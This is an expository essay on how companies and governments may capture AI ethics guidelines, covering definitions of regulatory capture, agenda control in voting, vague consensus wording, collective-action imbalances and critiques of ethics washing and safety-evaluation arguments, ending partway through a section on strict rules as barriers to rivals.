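# Whose values AI ethics guidelines record, and how companies and states can capture them

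## What AI ethics guidelines are and what it means to capture one

AI ethics guidelines are documents that set out principles or duties for building and using artificial intelligence. Companies, governments, international organisations, professional bodies and campaign groups have written them, mostly since 2016, and few have legal force. A typical guideline asks for AI that is transparent, fair and safe and that respects privacy. People disagree about what these principles require and which should take priority when they conflict, and the answer can force a company to give up a product or a government to give up a weapon. Critics have therefore long suspected that the parties with most at stake bend the guidelines to suit themselves. Social scientists call this capture. They developed the idea to explain the regulation of railways, airlines and banks, and when used carefully the term has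 a much narrower meaning than it does in political argument.

### Kinds of instrument

Guidelines are soft law, meaning rules that their authors expect people to follow but that no court enforces directly. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) is a clear example. The OECD is an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy states, and its recommendations do not bind the governments that adhere to them. They are still a political commitment, and other members expect an adhering government to do its best to follow them.

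Engineers in a standards body usually write technical standards, which must be precise enough for a tester to decide whether a product meets them. A code of practice, such as the one that accompanies the EU AI Act, is a detailed voluntary document that shows how to comply with a law. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company may withdraw and that no authority enforces.

All of these use the word "transparency", with very different consequences. Under the OECD principle, those who build or run AI systems should give "meaningful information" that suits the context and keeps up with what is technically possible. People should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and anyone harmed by a result should learn enough to challenge it. The principle also covers the data and reasoning behind a decision, but only "where feasible and useful", wording that nobody could test a product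 against.

Transparency becomes a standard only when somebody turns it into requirements that a tester can check. The OECD's members agreed that governments should promote technical standards for AI, and the engineers' association IEEE has written one, IEEE 7001, which grades autonomous systems by levels of transparency. To make transparency a legal duty, a legislature has to choose one meaning and attach a penalty, as the EU did when it required chatbot makers to let people know that they are talking to a machine.

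Naming a value in a guideline often changes nothing in practice. A company can list transparency among its values, disclose only what it already disclosed, and break no rule. The same can happen even with a demanding text. The *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) from UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, calls for "enforceable transparency protocols" that would cover information of public interest held privately. But states apply the Recommendation "on a voluntary basis", so the protocols are enforceable only where a state chooses to make them so.

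### From principles to law

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected every set of AI principles they could find. Of the 84 documents, 88% had appeared after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. More than a third came from the United States and the United Kingdom, while African and South American countries took part only through international bodies. Issuers addressed 24 of the documents to their own staff, members or field.

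No principle appeared in all 84 documents. Five appeared in more than half: transparency (73 documents), justice and fairness (68), non-maleficence, or avoiding harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47). Solidarity, which mostly concerned AI's effects on workers, appeared in six.

Jobin and colleagues saw a convergence, but the counts depend on broad headings. Transparency, for instance, included explainability, disclosure and communication, so a document that recommended releasing source code and one that recommended a notice that AI was in use could both count as supporting it. The remedies varied partly with the issuer. Data-protection offices and non-profit organisations were the main supporters of audits, while suggestions for technical solutions came mostly from the private sector. Companies tended to say that AI should benefit customers; other answers included "humanity" and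 "all sentient creatures".

Jobin and colleagues concluded that the documents differed on what the principles meant, why they mattered, whom and what they covered, and how to put them into practice. It was also unclear which principle should take priority and who would enforce any of them. Some of the demands conflicted. For example, developers who want to reduce bias may need larger and more varied collections of data, while the people described in the data may want more control over it. The review is now dated, and it measured what guidelines contained, not what anybody did about them. Still, it showed that many of these texts left difficult choices for somebody to make later, which matters for any later charge of capture.

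Governments soon began to write joint principles. OECD ministers adopted theirs in May 2019, as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. More than 50 experts from government, industry, trade unions, civil society and universities had done the preparatory work in four meetings. A month later the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, welcomed principles drawn from the OECD's. The OECD changed its definition of an AI system in 2023 and revised the text more widely in May 2024. The 2024 revision covered disinformation and the safe shutdown of systems that behave in undesired ways, and it gave more detail on the information developers and operators should provide.

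UNESCO's Recommendation followed in November 2021. Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation* reported that all 193 member states backed it, including China and the United Kingdom. The United States was not a member at the time. The Recommendation's transparency provisions go further than the OECD's. Under them, a person whose rights are affected by a decision should be able to learn the reasons for it and make their case to a staff member who has the power to correct it. Where AI seriously threatens human rights, transparency may include sharing code or datasets.

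Since then much of the argument has moved to binding law, above all the EU AI Act, which can also be captured. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that laws written for a particular technology are especially prone to capture, because a poor rule harms each member of the public a little and may benefit a few large firms a great deal. He would rather rely on general law, such as the rules on fraud and on compensation for harm. Even readers who doubt that remedy can accept part of his argument, since companies have more reason to fight over the wording of a text that carries penalties than over a list of values.

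### What a charge of capture must show

Dickinson's reasoning goes back to *The theory of economic regulation*, a 1971 article by the Chicago economist George Stigler. Stigler held that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and serves mainly its benefit. The state can coerce, which no company can do, and an industry may use that power to obtain subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices. The gains go to a few firms, which have every reason to organise, while the costs fall on millions of voters, few of whom will find the issue worth studying. Stigler's example was the quota on imported oil, which he thought cost American consumers at least $5 billion a year.

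Stigler allowed that some "other group of like-minded people" might use the state in the same way, so the theory has never been only about companies. He also overstated the theory. Carrigan and Coglianese observe in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that businesses often oppose costly rules and lose. They add that the phrase "regulatory capture" does not appear in Stigler's article, although nearly everybody associates it with the article.

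The most useful definition for present purposes comes from two Harvard scholars who thought that their colleagues were finding capture everywhere on thin evidence. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define it as the process, or the result, by which regulation moves consistently or repeatedly away from the public interest and towards the interests of the industry that it governs, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". They accept that one can put another special interest, such as a trade union, in the industry's place. Somebody who alleges capture should then be able to supply:

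- an account of the public interest, stated clearly enough that evidence or argument could prove it wrong;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the special interest;
- deliberate action by the special interest, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

All of these are harder to supply for an AI guideline than for an airline tariff. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, reports 17 interviews in which AI policy experts were asked about the public interest and named 14 different goals for regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the interviews, and no other goal came up nearly as often. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, an online magazine on economics and policy, proposes checking whether an agency has departed from the purpose that the legislature wrote into the statute. A guideline has no statute behind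 it, but it usually has a declared aim, which can partly substitute for one. Declared aims tend to be mixed, however. The OECD's members wanted to foster innovation and trust while respecting human rights, so a critic who holds them to human rights alone has already taken a side. An interested party may also have helped to write the aim, which would make it a biased standard.

Showing a shift requires a starting point, such as an earlier draft or edition, and showing action requires some record of what the interested party did. A motive or a confident prediction is not enough. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to try to abolish the new federal railway commission, because it would eventually take "the business and railroad view of things". Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter is proof only of what Olney expected, though scholars have quoted it ever since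 as proof of capture.

The action need not be corrupt. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) lists superior expertise, the movement of staff between government and industry, and the power to set the agenda as common routes to capture. The requirement of intent is hard to meet, and Carpenter and Moss concede that it will lead them to miss some real cases. They could miss many among documents drafted largely in private. It probably makes sense to keep the test and treat "unproven" as a common verdict, distinct from "innocent".

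Capture also comes in degrees. In what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture, a special interest has made a rule worse, but the public is still better off with it than with no rule. In strong capture, the public would be better off if the rule were scrapped or replaced altogether. Capture can also reduce regulation. In "corrosive" capture, firms get rules loosened or left unenforced, whereas for Stigler capture mostly meant more regulation. A guideline can seldom keep a competitor out of a market, so corrosive capture is more likely for most of the documents discussed here.

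### Why a rule that pleases an industry may be sound

Stigler's method of inferring a rule's true purpose from who gained by it can mislead, as his own evidence shows. He found that in the early 1930s, American states set stricter weight limits for trucks where the average railway haul was shorter. Because trucks competed best with trains over short distances, he attributed the stricter limits to the railways' influence. But Carrigan and Coglianese, drawing on Carpenter, note that railway hauls may simply be longer in thinly populated states, where a heavy truck endangers fewer people. A legislature that cared only about safety might have set much the same limits.

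Stigler mentioned a better piece of evidence in passing. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more. Stopping at a second station does not make a truck do more damage to the road. It is reasonable to be suspicious when a private purpose fully explains a distinction and no public purpose can, although somebody would still have to document what the railways did.

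Drug regulation is a harder case, which the economist Sam Peltzman uses, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). American law requires companies to prove that a new drug is safe and effective. Large firms can bear the expense far more easily than small ones, so the rule helps them against their smaller rivals. It may also protect patients. The advantage to large firms is a real drawback of the rule, but it doesn't show whether they brought the rule about. Similarly, a large AI developer may welcome a guideline on safety testing because it already has a testing department, and the testing may still be worth having. Wei and colleagues likewise don't count influence as capture if it doesn't harm the public, or a bad policy as capture if companies had no part in it.

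### Capture, repurposing and compromise

Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture covers regulation "in law or application", and guidelines need the same distinction. Suppose, for illustration, that companies had pressed for the OECD's phrase "where feasible and useful" to avoid explaining their systems' decisions. If the drafters included it because of that pressure and the public lost by it, the companies would have captured the text. Now suppose instead that the drafters chose the phrase in good faith, but companies later persuaded officials to treat any explanation that costs money as not "feasible". The companies would then have captured the interpretation of the text without changing its wording. A critic would look for the first kind of capture in drafts and submissions, and for the second in guidance notes, audits and decisions about whom to pursue.

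Repurposing is the use of a guideline for an end other than its stated one, without changing its words or their accepted meaning. A company might cite its support for the OECD principles as a reason why parliament need not legislate on disclosure, or a government might cite them mainly to embarrass a rival state. Neither needs to have influenced the drafting, so evidence of repurposing is poor evidence that anybody captured the text, and critics who treat the two as the same claim more than they have shown. Repurposing can still do as much harm as capturing the text, since a well-written guideline may be a more persuasive argument against legislation than a weak one.

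Honest compromise is the hardest thing to tell apart from capture, because in both cases industry gets something it wanted, as parties to a bargain normally do. In Peltzman's extension of Stigler's theory, which Carrigan and Coglianese describe, officials look for the outcome that wins them the most support from all the groups concerned, so industry and consumers each get part of what they ask for. A qualifier in a guideline may only reflect such a bargain, or it may also have a good reason behind it. UNESCO's members, for example, agreed that the right level of transparency depends on context, explaining that openness can conflict with privacy, safety and security.

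Readers can test the stated reason for an exemption by checking whether it justifies everything the guideline exempts. Privacy is a good reason for a hospital to withhold the patient records used to train a diagnostic system, but not to hide from a patient that it used the system. If a guideline allowed both, the first exemption could well be a fair compromise, while the second would justify searching the drafts to find out who asked for it.

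## How disagreement about values gives organised interests room

People want different things from AI, so every guideline has to favour some people over others. If everybody agreed, drafters could write down what they wanted, and any departure from it would be easy to spot. An organised interest can exploit the disagreement by controlling the order in which drafters consider the options, or by defining vague words that everybody was willing to sign. It may also win by taking part when most of the people affected have no reason to. The worked examples below use invented numbers, except where a named source supplies them.

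### Control of the agenda

Suppose an international body is choosing between three drafts of an AI guideline. Draft P contains binding protections for the public. Draft G is voluntary and puts economic growth first. Draft S has broad exemptions for national security. The delegates form three blocs, none with a majority.

| Bloc | Share of votes | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
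| Protection | 40% | P | G | S |
| Growth | 35% | G | S | P |
| Security | 25% | S | P | G |

In head-to-head votes, P beats G by 65 to 35, G beats S by 75 to 25, and S beats P by 60 to 40. Each bloc ranks the options consistently, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this paradox in 1785, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014).

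Suppose the chair puts two drafts to a vote and then puts the winner against the third. If P and G go first, P wins and then loses to S. If G and S go first, G wins and then loses to P. If S and P go first, S wins and then loses to G. The draft that enters last always wins, so a chair who wants a voluntary guideline can get one by entering G last. The chair is the agenda-setter, the person who decides which options the group considers and in what order.

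The circle also weakens one common argument that capture has occurred. Whichever draft wins, a majority preferred a different one, so showing that most delegates wanted something stricter than G does not show that anything improper happened. A critic would do better to find out who chose the order of the votes and why.

Changing the voting method doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose each delegate gives two points to a first choice and one to a second. For every 100 delegates, G gets 110 points, P gets 105 and S gets 85, so G wins. If the body instead eliminates the draft with the fewest first choices and transfers its votes, S drops out and P beats G by 65 to 35. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters in which three well-known methods each put a different option first. Under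 the points method, P would easily beat G if they were the only drafts on the ballot, so supporters of G can win by getting S added, even though S finishes last.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that every method has some fault of this kind. His theorem concerns procedures that turn individual rankings of three or more options into one ranking for the group. He asked for five things:

- the procedure works whatever rankings people happen to have;
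- it always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a circle;
- if everybody prefers one option to another, the group ranking agrees;
- no single person's preferences prevail whatever the others want;
- the group's ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.

No procedure can satisfy all five conditions. Majority voting between pairs of options fails the second, and the points method fails the last. Some political theorists have concluded that "the will of the people" is an illusion. Others reply that Arrow's conditions are too demanding, or that his procedures use too little information because they ignore how strongly people feel.

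A cycle also needs a particular kind of disagreement. Suppose that all the delegates placed the drafts on one line, with P at one end, G in the middle and S at the other, and liked a draft less the further it lay from their favourite. The security bloc would then rank G above P. G would beat P by 60 to 40 and S by 75 to 25, and the order of the votes would not matter. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that such "single-peaked" preferences never produce a cycle if the number of voters is odd. Discussion sometimes moves people towards such a shared line. The three blocs form a cycle because they disagree about both how binding the guideline should be and how far it should reach into the state's own affairs.

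When more than one question is in dispute, an agenda-setter may in theory have much more control over the outcome. McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, treated each proposal as a point on a map and assumed that voters prefer whatever lies closer to their own ideal point. On a map with two or more dimensions, there is almost never a point that beats or ties every other. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, explain that when there is no such point, a series of majority votes can lead from any point to any other. An agenda-setter could therefore lead the group step by step to his own favourite, however extreme. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended the result to much more general preferences and added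 that the votes could end at an option that everybody likes less than some alternative.

No real chair has that much power, because he would have to know what every delegate wanted, and delegates would have to back each new proposal even when they barely preferred it. Feld and colleagues also show that majority voting pulls outcomes towards the centre of opinion. The closer a group comes to having a natural centre, the harder it is to move outcomes away from it. Doing so typically takes an impractically long series of votes, or proposals that swing wildly from one side to the other.

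Delegates can defend themselves by voting strategically. If the protection bloc knows that S will come last, it can see that P would win the first vote and then lose to S, the draft the bloc likes least. The bloc does better to vote first for G, which then beats S. This spoils the chair's original plan, but a chair who expects strategic voting can still obtain any of the three drafts. When all the blocs look ahead, putting S last produces G, putting P last produces S, and putting G last produces P.

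Procedural rules offer more protection. Feld and colleagues cite a 1984 proof by the political scientists Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast, which applies when the chair must announce the whole agenda in advance and voters look ahead to later votes. It shows that the chair cannot obtain a proposal if the status quo beats both that proposal and everything the proposal beats. A simpler rule, normal in British and American legislatures, puts the status quo to the vote last. If a voluntary guideline like G is already in force, S can never replace it under this rule, because S would lose the final vote by 75 to 25. The chair can only keep G or let P through. Rules like this probably explain much of the stability of real legislatures. But anyone who can foresee which draft a rule favours has a reason to fight over the rule.

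### Vagueness as the price of consensus

Majority voting is a poor model for a document like UNESCO's Recommendation, which every member state backed. When any party can refuse to sign, drafters look for wording that everyone will accept. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorised agreement, one that people can accept without agreeing on the principles behind it.

The idea has two versions, which work in opposite directions. Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, described people in legal disputes who agree on a particular result, and on narrow reasons for it, without settling their deeper differences. When an abstraction divides them, they turn to something more specific. AI guidelines usually record the reverse, agreement on an abstraction with the specifics postponed. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*,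 also covers agreement on abstractions, such as "freedom of speech" and "equality under the law", and considers it crucial to making a constitution. But courts usually work out what a constitution's phrases require, and most AI guidelines have no comparable body to interpret them.

Sunstein regards agreement on particulars as a source of social stability and a way for people who disagree to show each other respect. Stix and Maas (2021) recommend something similar for AI policy in *Bridging the Gap*. They argue that researchers worried about AI's present harms can work with those worried about its long-term dangers on selected policies without settling their differences. Both sides would know which policy they were supporting, whereas the signatories of an abstract principle may not.

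In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020), a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, sensibly distinguishes between people supporting one principle for different reasons, which he thinks is good, and disagreeing about what it requires, which he sees as a problem. His example is fairness. Some people apply it only to processes, so that a system should be free of harmful bias, while others also apply it to outcomes, including who gains and who loses from the technology.

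Suppose a guideline requires lending systems to be "fair", and a banking association and a consumer group have both signed it. A bank's system approves every applicant whose estimated risk of default is below 5 per cent. It approves 600 of 1,000 applicants from a rich district and 300 of 1,000 from a poor one. The bank calls this fair because it applied the same rule to everybody and its estimates are equally accurate in both districts. The consumer group calls it unfair because applicants from the poor district are half as likely to get a loan. The bank's reading requires no change, while the consumer group's might require the bank to lend to 300 more people whom it considers too risky.

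The drafters avoided an argument about those 300 loans by choosing a word that both sides could accept. Somebody else will now have to settle it, perhaps a regulator, an auditor or a committee of engineers writing a technical standard. If nobody has the authority to interpret the guideline, the bank will interpret it by default.

Signatories can also read "human oversight" differently. One may mean an official who studies each case before the system's recommendation takes effect, and another an official who can switch the system off. Even the stricter reading leaves a lot open. If a welfare office has one person approve 1,000 decisions in an eight-hour day, she has less than half a minute for each, but the office can still report that a human approved them all.

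Vague wording does not always help industry. A strict regulator could adopt the consumer group's reading of "fair", whereas a precise text written under pressure from banks might have fixed the lenient reading for years. Vagueness is not in itself capture, but it postpones the decision to a stage where the questions are often more technical and fewer people are watching, which tends to favour groups with the resources to keep following the process.

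### Unequal stakes

The economist Mancur Olson explained which groups are likely to organise in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Stigler applied similar reasoning to regulation six years later. Take a proposed AI rule that would cost five firms €200 million each and benefit 400 million people by €3 each. The total benefit of €1.2 billion exceeds the total cost of €1 billion, so the rule is worth having.

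Suppose a €5 million lobbying campaign would raise the chance of defeating the rule by ten percentage points. A firm that paid for the whole campaign itself would gain €20 million on average, four times what it spent. An equally effective counter-campaign at the same cost would be worth €120 million to the public and would cost little more than a cent per person. But nobody would spend €5 million to protect an expected 30 cents of their own, and one person's cent makes no difference to the result.

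Olson argued that people with a common interest will not necessarily act on it. A good rule protects everybody, including those who did nothing to obtain it, so each person does best to leave the work to others. Small groups can often overcome this because one member's share of the benefit may be large enough to justify acting alone. Large groups usually need compulsion or a benefit reserved for members, such as a trade union's legal help.

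The number of firms matters as well as their wealth. If the same €1 billion cost fell on 1,000 small companies, each would lose €1 million and could expect to gain only €100,000 from the €5 million campaign, so none would pay for it alone. A few large AI developers are therefore better placed to oppose a guideline than a thousand small users of AI with the same total amount at stake. A defence ministry that wants an exemption has a similar advantage because it already employs people to follow the negotiations.

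Disagreement among the public makes the imbalance worse. The five firms only have to agree to oppose the rule, while the 400 million people have to agree on what they want before they can campaign for it. They may divide as the three blocs did, whatever surveys find about public opinion as a whole. A firm that prefers a voluntary guideline can also support people who sincerely believe that growth should come first. The firm does not have to persuade or deceive them, and their sincerity makes its influence harder to detect.

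Olson's argument, taken literally, predicts less resistance to industry than there is. Campaign groups have written their own AI guidelines, and Carrigan and Coglianese observed that businesses often lose fights over regulation. People give time and money out of conviction, and a politician may win votes by taking up a cause that no individual voter would organise to support. Firms also disagree with one another about which rules they want.

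### Whose preferences count

The calculation that justified the rule, €1.2 billion against €1 billion, depended on a moral decision about which 400 million people to count. Gabriel asks who has the right to make such choices when people hold reasonable but conflicting beliefs. He argues that even someone who had found the true moral theory would be unlikely to persuade everyone else of it. Building that theory into a powerful technology would therefore mean imposing it on them, which could become a form of domination.

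Gabriel looks for fair ways of choosing the principles that AI systems should follow. People might start from human rights, which many cultures support for different reasons, or ask what they would choose if they did not know their own beliefs or position in society. They might also vote after public discussion. Gabriel considers ethics guidelines as a possible source of principles but, citing the review by Jobin and colleagues, doubts that they yet express a worldwide consensus.

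Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that voting can't avoid imposing somebody's values, because somebody must first decide whose views to include, how to find out what those views are and how to combine them. Different decisions produce different results, so there is no single "view of society" to discover. A self-driving car that learns from its passengers how fast to travel ignores everybody else who has to live with the pollution. A process open only to adults leaves out the quarter of humanity under 15, and every process leaves out future generations unless somebody decides to represent them. Voting on whom to include doesn't solve the problem, because somebody has to decide who takes part in that vote. Women in the United States, for example, first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them.

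Some AI companies already face this choice when they train a model to follow a written list of principles, known as a constitution. Conitzer and colleagues note that the researchers who introduced the method described their choice of principles as "fairly ad-hoc" and made for research purposes. Conitzer and colleagues want developers to draw on voting theory when deciding whom to consult and how to combine the answers. That would make the decisions more careful and easier to inspect, though somebody would still have to make them. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* about machines that take their morals from a combination of people's views. They argue that combining the views only moves the moral choice elsewhere, where it is often hidden.

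Seth Baum (2024) points out in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* that an interested party could also manipulate each of these decisions. It could admit only its allies, ask loaded questions, or group the participants to its own advantage, as politicians do when they redraw electoral districts. Baum writes about AI systems that learn society's values, but the organisers of a public consultation have the same opportunities. If they announce that 90 per cent of respondents supported a draft, the figure means little unless readers know whom they invited and what they asked.

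Baum defines manipulation broadly enough to include teaching philosophy, which changes people's values, so he needs a way to tell good influence from bad. He argues that the standard cannot come from society's combined values, because the influence has changed them. Anyone who accuses a company of capturing a guideline faces the same difficulty, and so does the company if it replies that everyone involved agreed.

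## The view that companies use ethics and safety language for their own ends

Some critics of the AI industry, mostly academics and campaign groups, say that companies promote ethics guidelines and safety research so that governments will leave them alone or pass only weak laws. Others, mainly investors, free-market writers and supporters of open models (which anyone can download and modify), say that the biggest companies talk about danger because they want strict laws that smaller rivals could not afford to obey. Both groups use the word "capture", and both tend to have better evidence of the companies' motives than of any effect.

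### Ethics as a substitute for law

"Ethics washing" means using ethical language to look responsible without accepting real limits on conduct. The law professor Chris Marsden used the phrase at a Cambridge conference in May 2018, and Wagner (2018) built an argument around it in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*. Policymakers agreed that they had to do something about new technology, but not on what to do. Ethics suited those who were unable or unwilling to regulate, and Wagner wrote that in their debates it had become "the new 'industry self-regulation'".

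One of Wagner's examples was a conference panel at which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team kept stressing how ethically the company behaved. DeepMind had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis, which she blamed on the British government. Another example was the European Commission's plan to base AI ethics guidelines on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Wagner asked why the Commission did not enforce the Charter instead, since people can defend its rights in court. The Commission had threatened stricter rules without saying what would trigger them, so Wagner concluded that it would probably act only after frequent and well-publicised violations, which would give anyone who wanted a binding law a motive to break the guidelines.

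One employee's remarks and a public authority's plan are thin evidence for a charge against companies. The charge is also partly out of date, because the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. Ethics guidelines did not permanently replace law there, though they may have delayed it. Wagner's essay is more useful for its questions for judging any guideline, such as whether the guideline explains what happens when its commitments conflict with existing law.

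*Constructing Commercial Data Ethics* (Taylor and Dencik, 2020) draws on interviews and observation at technology firms and policy events between 2014 and 2019. Larger firms treated ethics as a kind of insurance against public panic, while others used it to limit damage to their reputations or as a branch of corporate social responsibility. Some people in the field saw ethical discussion as a way to keep the digital economy running without interruption from the law.

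Taylor and Dencik also explain how a company can follow an ethics code and still do harm. Most codes address the individual employee. An analyst can obtain consent, store data securely and respect confidentiality while her employer uses the results to violate people's rights. Their example is the use of Facebook data to target American voters in 2016. Cambridge Analytica and Global Science Research worked together on it, and people at each claimed to have respected privacy and research ethics in their own part of the work. More detailed codes list specific harms, but employees may then feel free to do anything not on the list.

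Companies also pay for much of the academic work on AI ethics. Parviainen, in *Big Tech's Capitalization of AI Ethics*, describes a "virtue economy" in which technology companies are the buyers and university ethics laboratories are the suppliers. Facebook gave the Technical University of Munich $7.5 million in 2019 for an AI ethics centre. In 2023 a company could pay $75,000 to sponsor FAccT, the main academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing, and have its logo displayed and its name read out at the opening and closing sessions.

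The obvious objection is that sponsored researchers still criticise their sponsors, sometimes at that very conference. Parviainen, following earlier work by Thao Phan and colleagues, answers that companies want to benefit from scholars' reputation for independence, which scholars who never criticised anybody would not have. That may well be true, but it makes the theory hard to test, because both silence and criticism would then count as evidence that the funding benefits the company. A better test would be whether the funding changed which questions researchers asked, or whether a company dropped a product because of what they found.

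Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, thinks that critics of ethics washing have often overreached. She agrees that companies have used the word "ethics" to support deregulation and self-regulation. But some critics now equate ethics with companies' ethics boards and codes, and dismiss moral philosophy as a cover story or ivory-tower talk. Bietti calls this "ethics bashing". She sees philosophy as a way of evaluating any arrangement, including self-regulation, that does not favour one form of governance over another. A critic who says that a company's fairness principle is too weak is making an ethical argument, because the criticism depends on some idea of what fairness requires. Green (2021) similarly says the dispute is about what "ethics" entails and who gets to define it, since hardly anybody objects to being ethical.

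### Safety research as a reason to wait

More recent critics have extended the charge from ethics to safety. Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, warns that a discussion dominated by governments and corporations may give harmful systems "a veneer of safety". Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, examine the mechanics in more detail, using legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 distinction between two ways of reducing a law's burden. A company can avoid the law by designing its technology to fall outside it, as file-sharing services such as Napster tried to do with copyright, or it can get the law changed.

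Synthetic data is one of their examples of avoidance. A company can train a program on real patients' records and have it produce artificial records that are statistically similar. Privacy laws mostly protect information collected about identifiable people. The company can argue that it generated the new records instead of collecting them, and that they identify nobody, so it doesn't need anyone's consent to reuse them. It can also say, perhaps accurately, that the technique protects privacy. Google used a related argument when the EU consulted on its AI Act. It wanted privacy-enhancing technologies to have priority, and pointed out that this would make it hard to give the authorities the direct access to datasets that the draft required.

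Yew and Judge concentrate on evaluations, the tests that developers run to find out what a model can do, when they discuss how companies change the law. Several leading companies have made "if-then" commitments to add certain safeguards if a test shows that a model has reached a certain level of ability. Companies present the tests as scientific and rigorous when they describe these commitments, but stress how young the science is when they respond to proposed laws. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, told the American government in 2023 that evaluation practices were "nascent" and that officials should help them to mature. In 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote about a California safety bill, SB 1047, that the early state of the science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Companies then fund more research on evaluation, which makes their own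 commitments look more credible and gives them another reason to ask lawmakers for time.

The two statements are less contradictory than Yew and Judge make them sound. A test can be good enough that a careful developer should slow down because of its result, yet too unreliable to serve as the basis for a fine. Yew and Judge also say that they do not consider the techniques ineffective. The immaturity of the science is a good reason not to write a particular test into a statute, where it might stay long after researchers had abandoned it, but it does not justify keeping the results of today's tests secret or leaving employees who report a danger without protection. A company that cited it to oppose legally required tests, disclosure of results and whistleblower protection alike would be using a sound argument as a pretext.

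### What interviews and news reports can establish

Much of this rests on examples that critics chose because they fitted their argument. Two research projects have collected evidence more systematically. For one, Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with experts in January and February 2024. They showed the experts a table of ways companies might influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. Experts identified agenda-setting as important in 15 interviews, advocacy such as lobbying and private meetings in 13, academic capture in 10, and "information management", mostly the withholding of facts about models and training data, in nine.

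Agenda-setting here includes influencing which problems officials worry about and which solutions seem normal, as well as deciding the order of votes. Interviewees mentioned claims that regulation would make the United States lose its race with China, and company safety policies that officials then treat as the starting point for law. A former congressional staffer said that companies like arguing about technical details, where they know far more than their critics. The staffer also said that companies often fund academics who already agree with them, which is cheaper than changing anyone's mind and involves no dishonesty on either side.

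The numbers measure how many experts thought a channel important, not how often companies used it or whether it changed any rule. Wei and colleagues chose their interviewees partly by referral and convenience, and deliberately approached nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose models. Ten of the interviews were with people from civil society organisations. Even so, most of the experts did not think American policy on general-purpose AI was in a state of capture, which people who cite the study as proof of capture tend to leave out. Many did worry about how much influence companies had.

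Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, drew up a list of 27 "mechanisms" of capture, from lobbying and bribery to exaggerating what a technology can do, and looked for them in 100 news articles. They found 249 instances. The most common kinds were attempts to shape public discussion and what they call elusion of law, in which companies ignored laws on matters such as privacy and copyright or interpreted them to suit themselves. About half the articles contained an argument that the researchers thought served to justify capture, most often that regulation stifles innovation, followed by complaints about red tape. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calls such arguments a "narrative attack" on regulation.

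The choice of articles strongly affected the results. Twenty-five came from a private forum where researchers shared news about the subject. The other 75 were Reuters stories from periods around four events: the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, and the final negotiations on the EU AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the forum articles but only 3% of the Reuters ones, and the movement of staff between government and industry appeared in 24% and 5%. Neither lobbying figure measures how common lobbying is, because companies do most of it out of sight and the forum's members chose stories about this kind of activity.

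The categories were also difficult to apply. Two researchers read each article separately, and at first they recorded exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled the differences by discussion, a respectable method, but another team might have settled them differently. Many of the 249 instances would also not count as capture under the stricter definition of Carpenter and Moss. A company that ignores copyright law is breaking a rule, not shaping it in its own favour. An official who says that regulation harms innovation may have picked up the idea from a lobbyist or may simply believe it. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how any of this affected regulation. Their list is best used as a guide to what an investigator should look for.

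Ericson, Carli and colleagues (2025), in *AI Policy for Whom?*, make the broadest version of the charge. They argue that the EU AI Act and the OECD principles put growth and innovation ahead of justice and collective welfare, and that this reflects the power of capital, exercised partly through lobbying. They propose an openly anti-capitalist policy built on redistribution and democratic control of technology. They are right that guidelines take a market economy for granted, but their theory of capture is too general. Most governments and most of their voters favour economic growth. If favouring growth makes a guideline captured, then nearly all guidelines are captured, and the term no longer distinguishes the OECD's text from one that a company drafted for itself.

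### Strict rules as a barrier to smaller rivals

The opposite charge follows Stigler, who thought that industries seek regulation to keep out competitors. Suppose a licence to train AI models requires €20 million of safety testing a year. That is 0.1% of sales for a company that sells €20 billion a year, but half for a start-up that sells €40 million. The large company would gladly pay if having fewer rivals brought in more than €20 million a year in extra profit. Developers of open models could hardly guarantee that their models stayed safe, because they cannot control what people do with them after downloading them.

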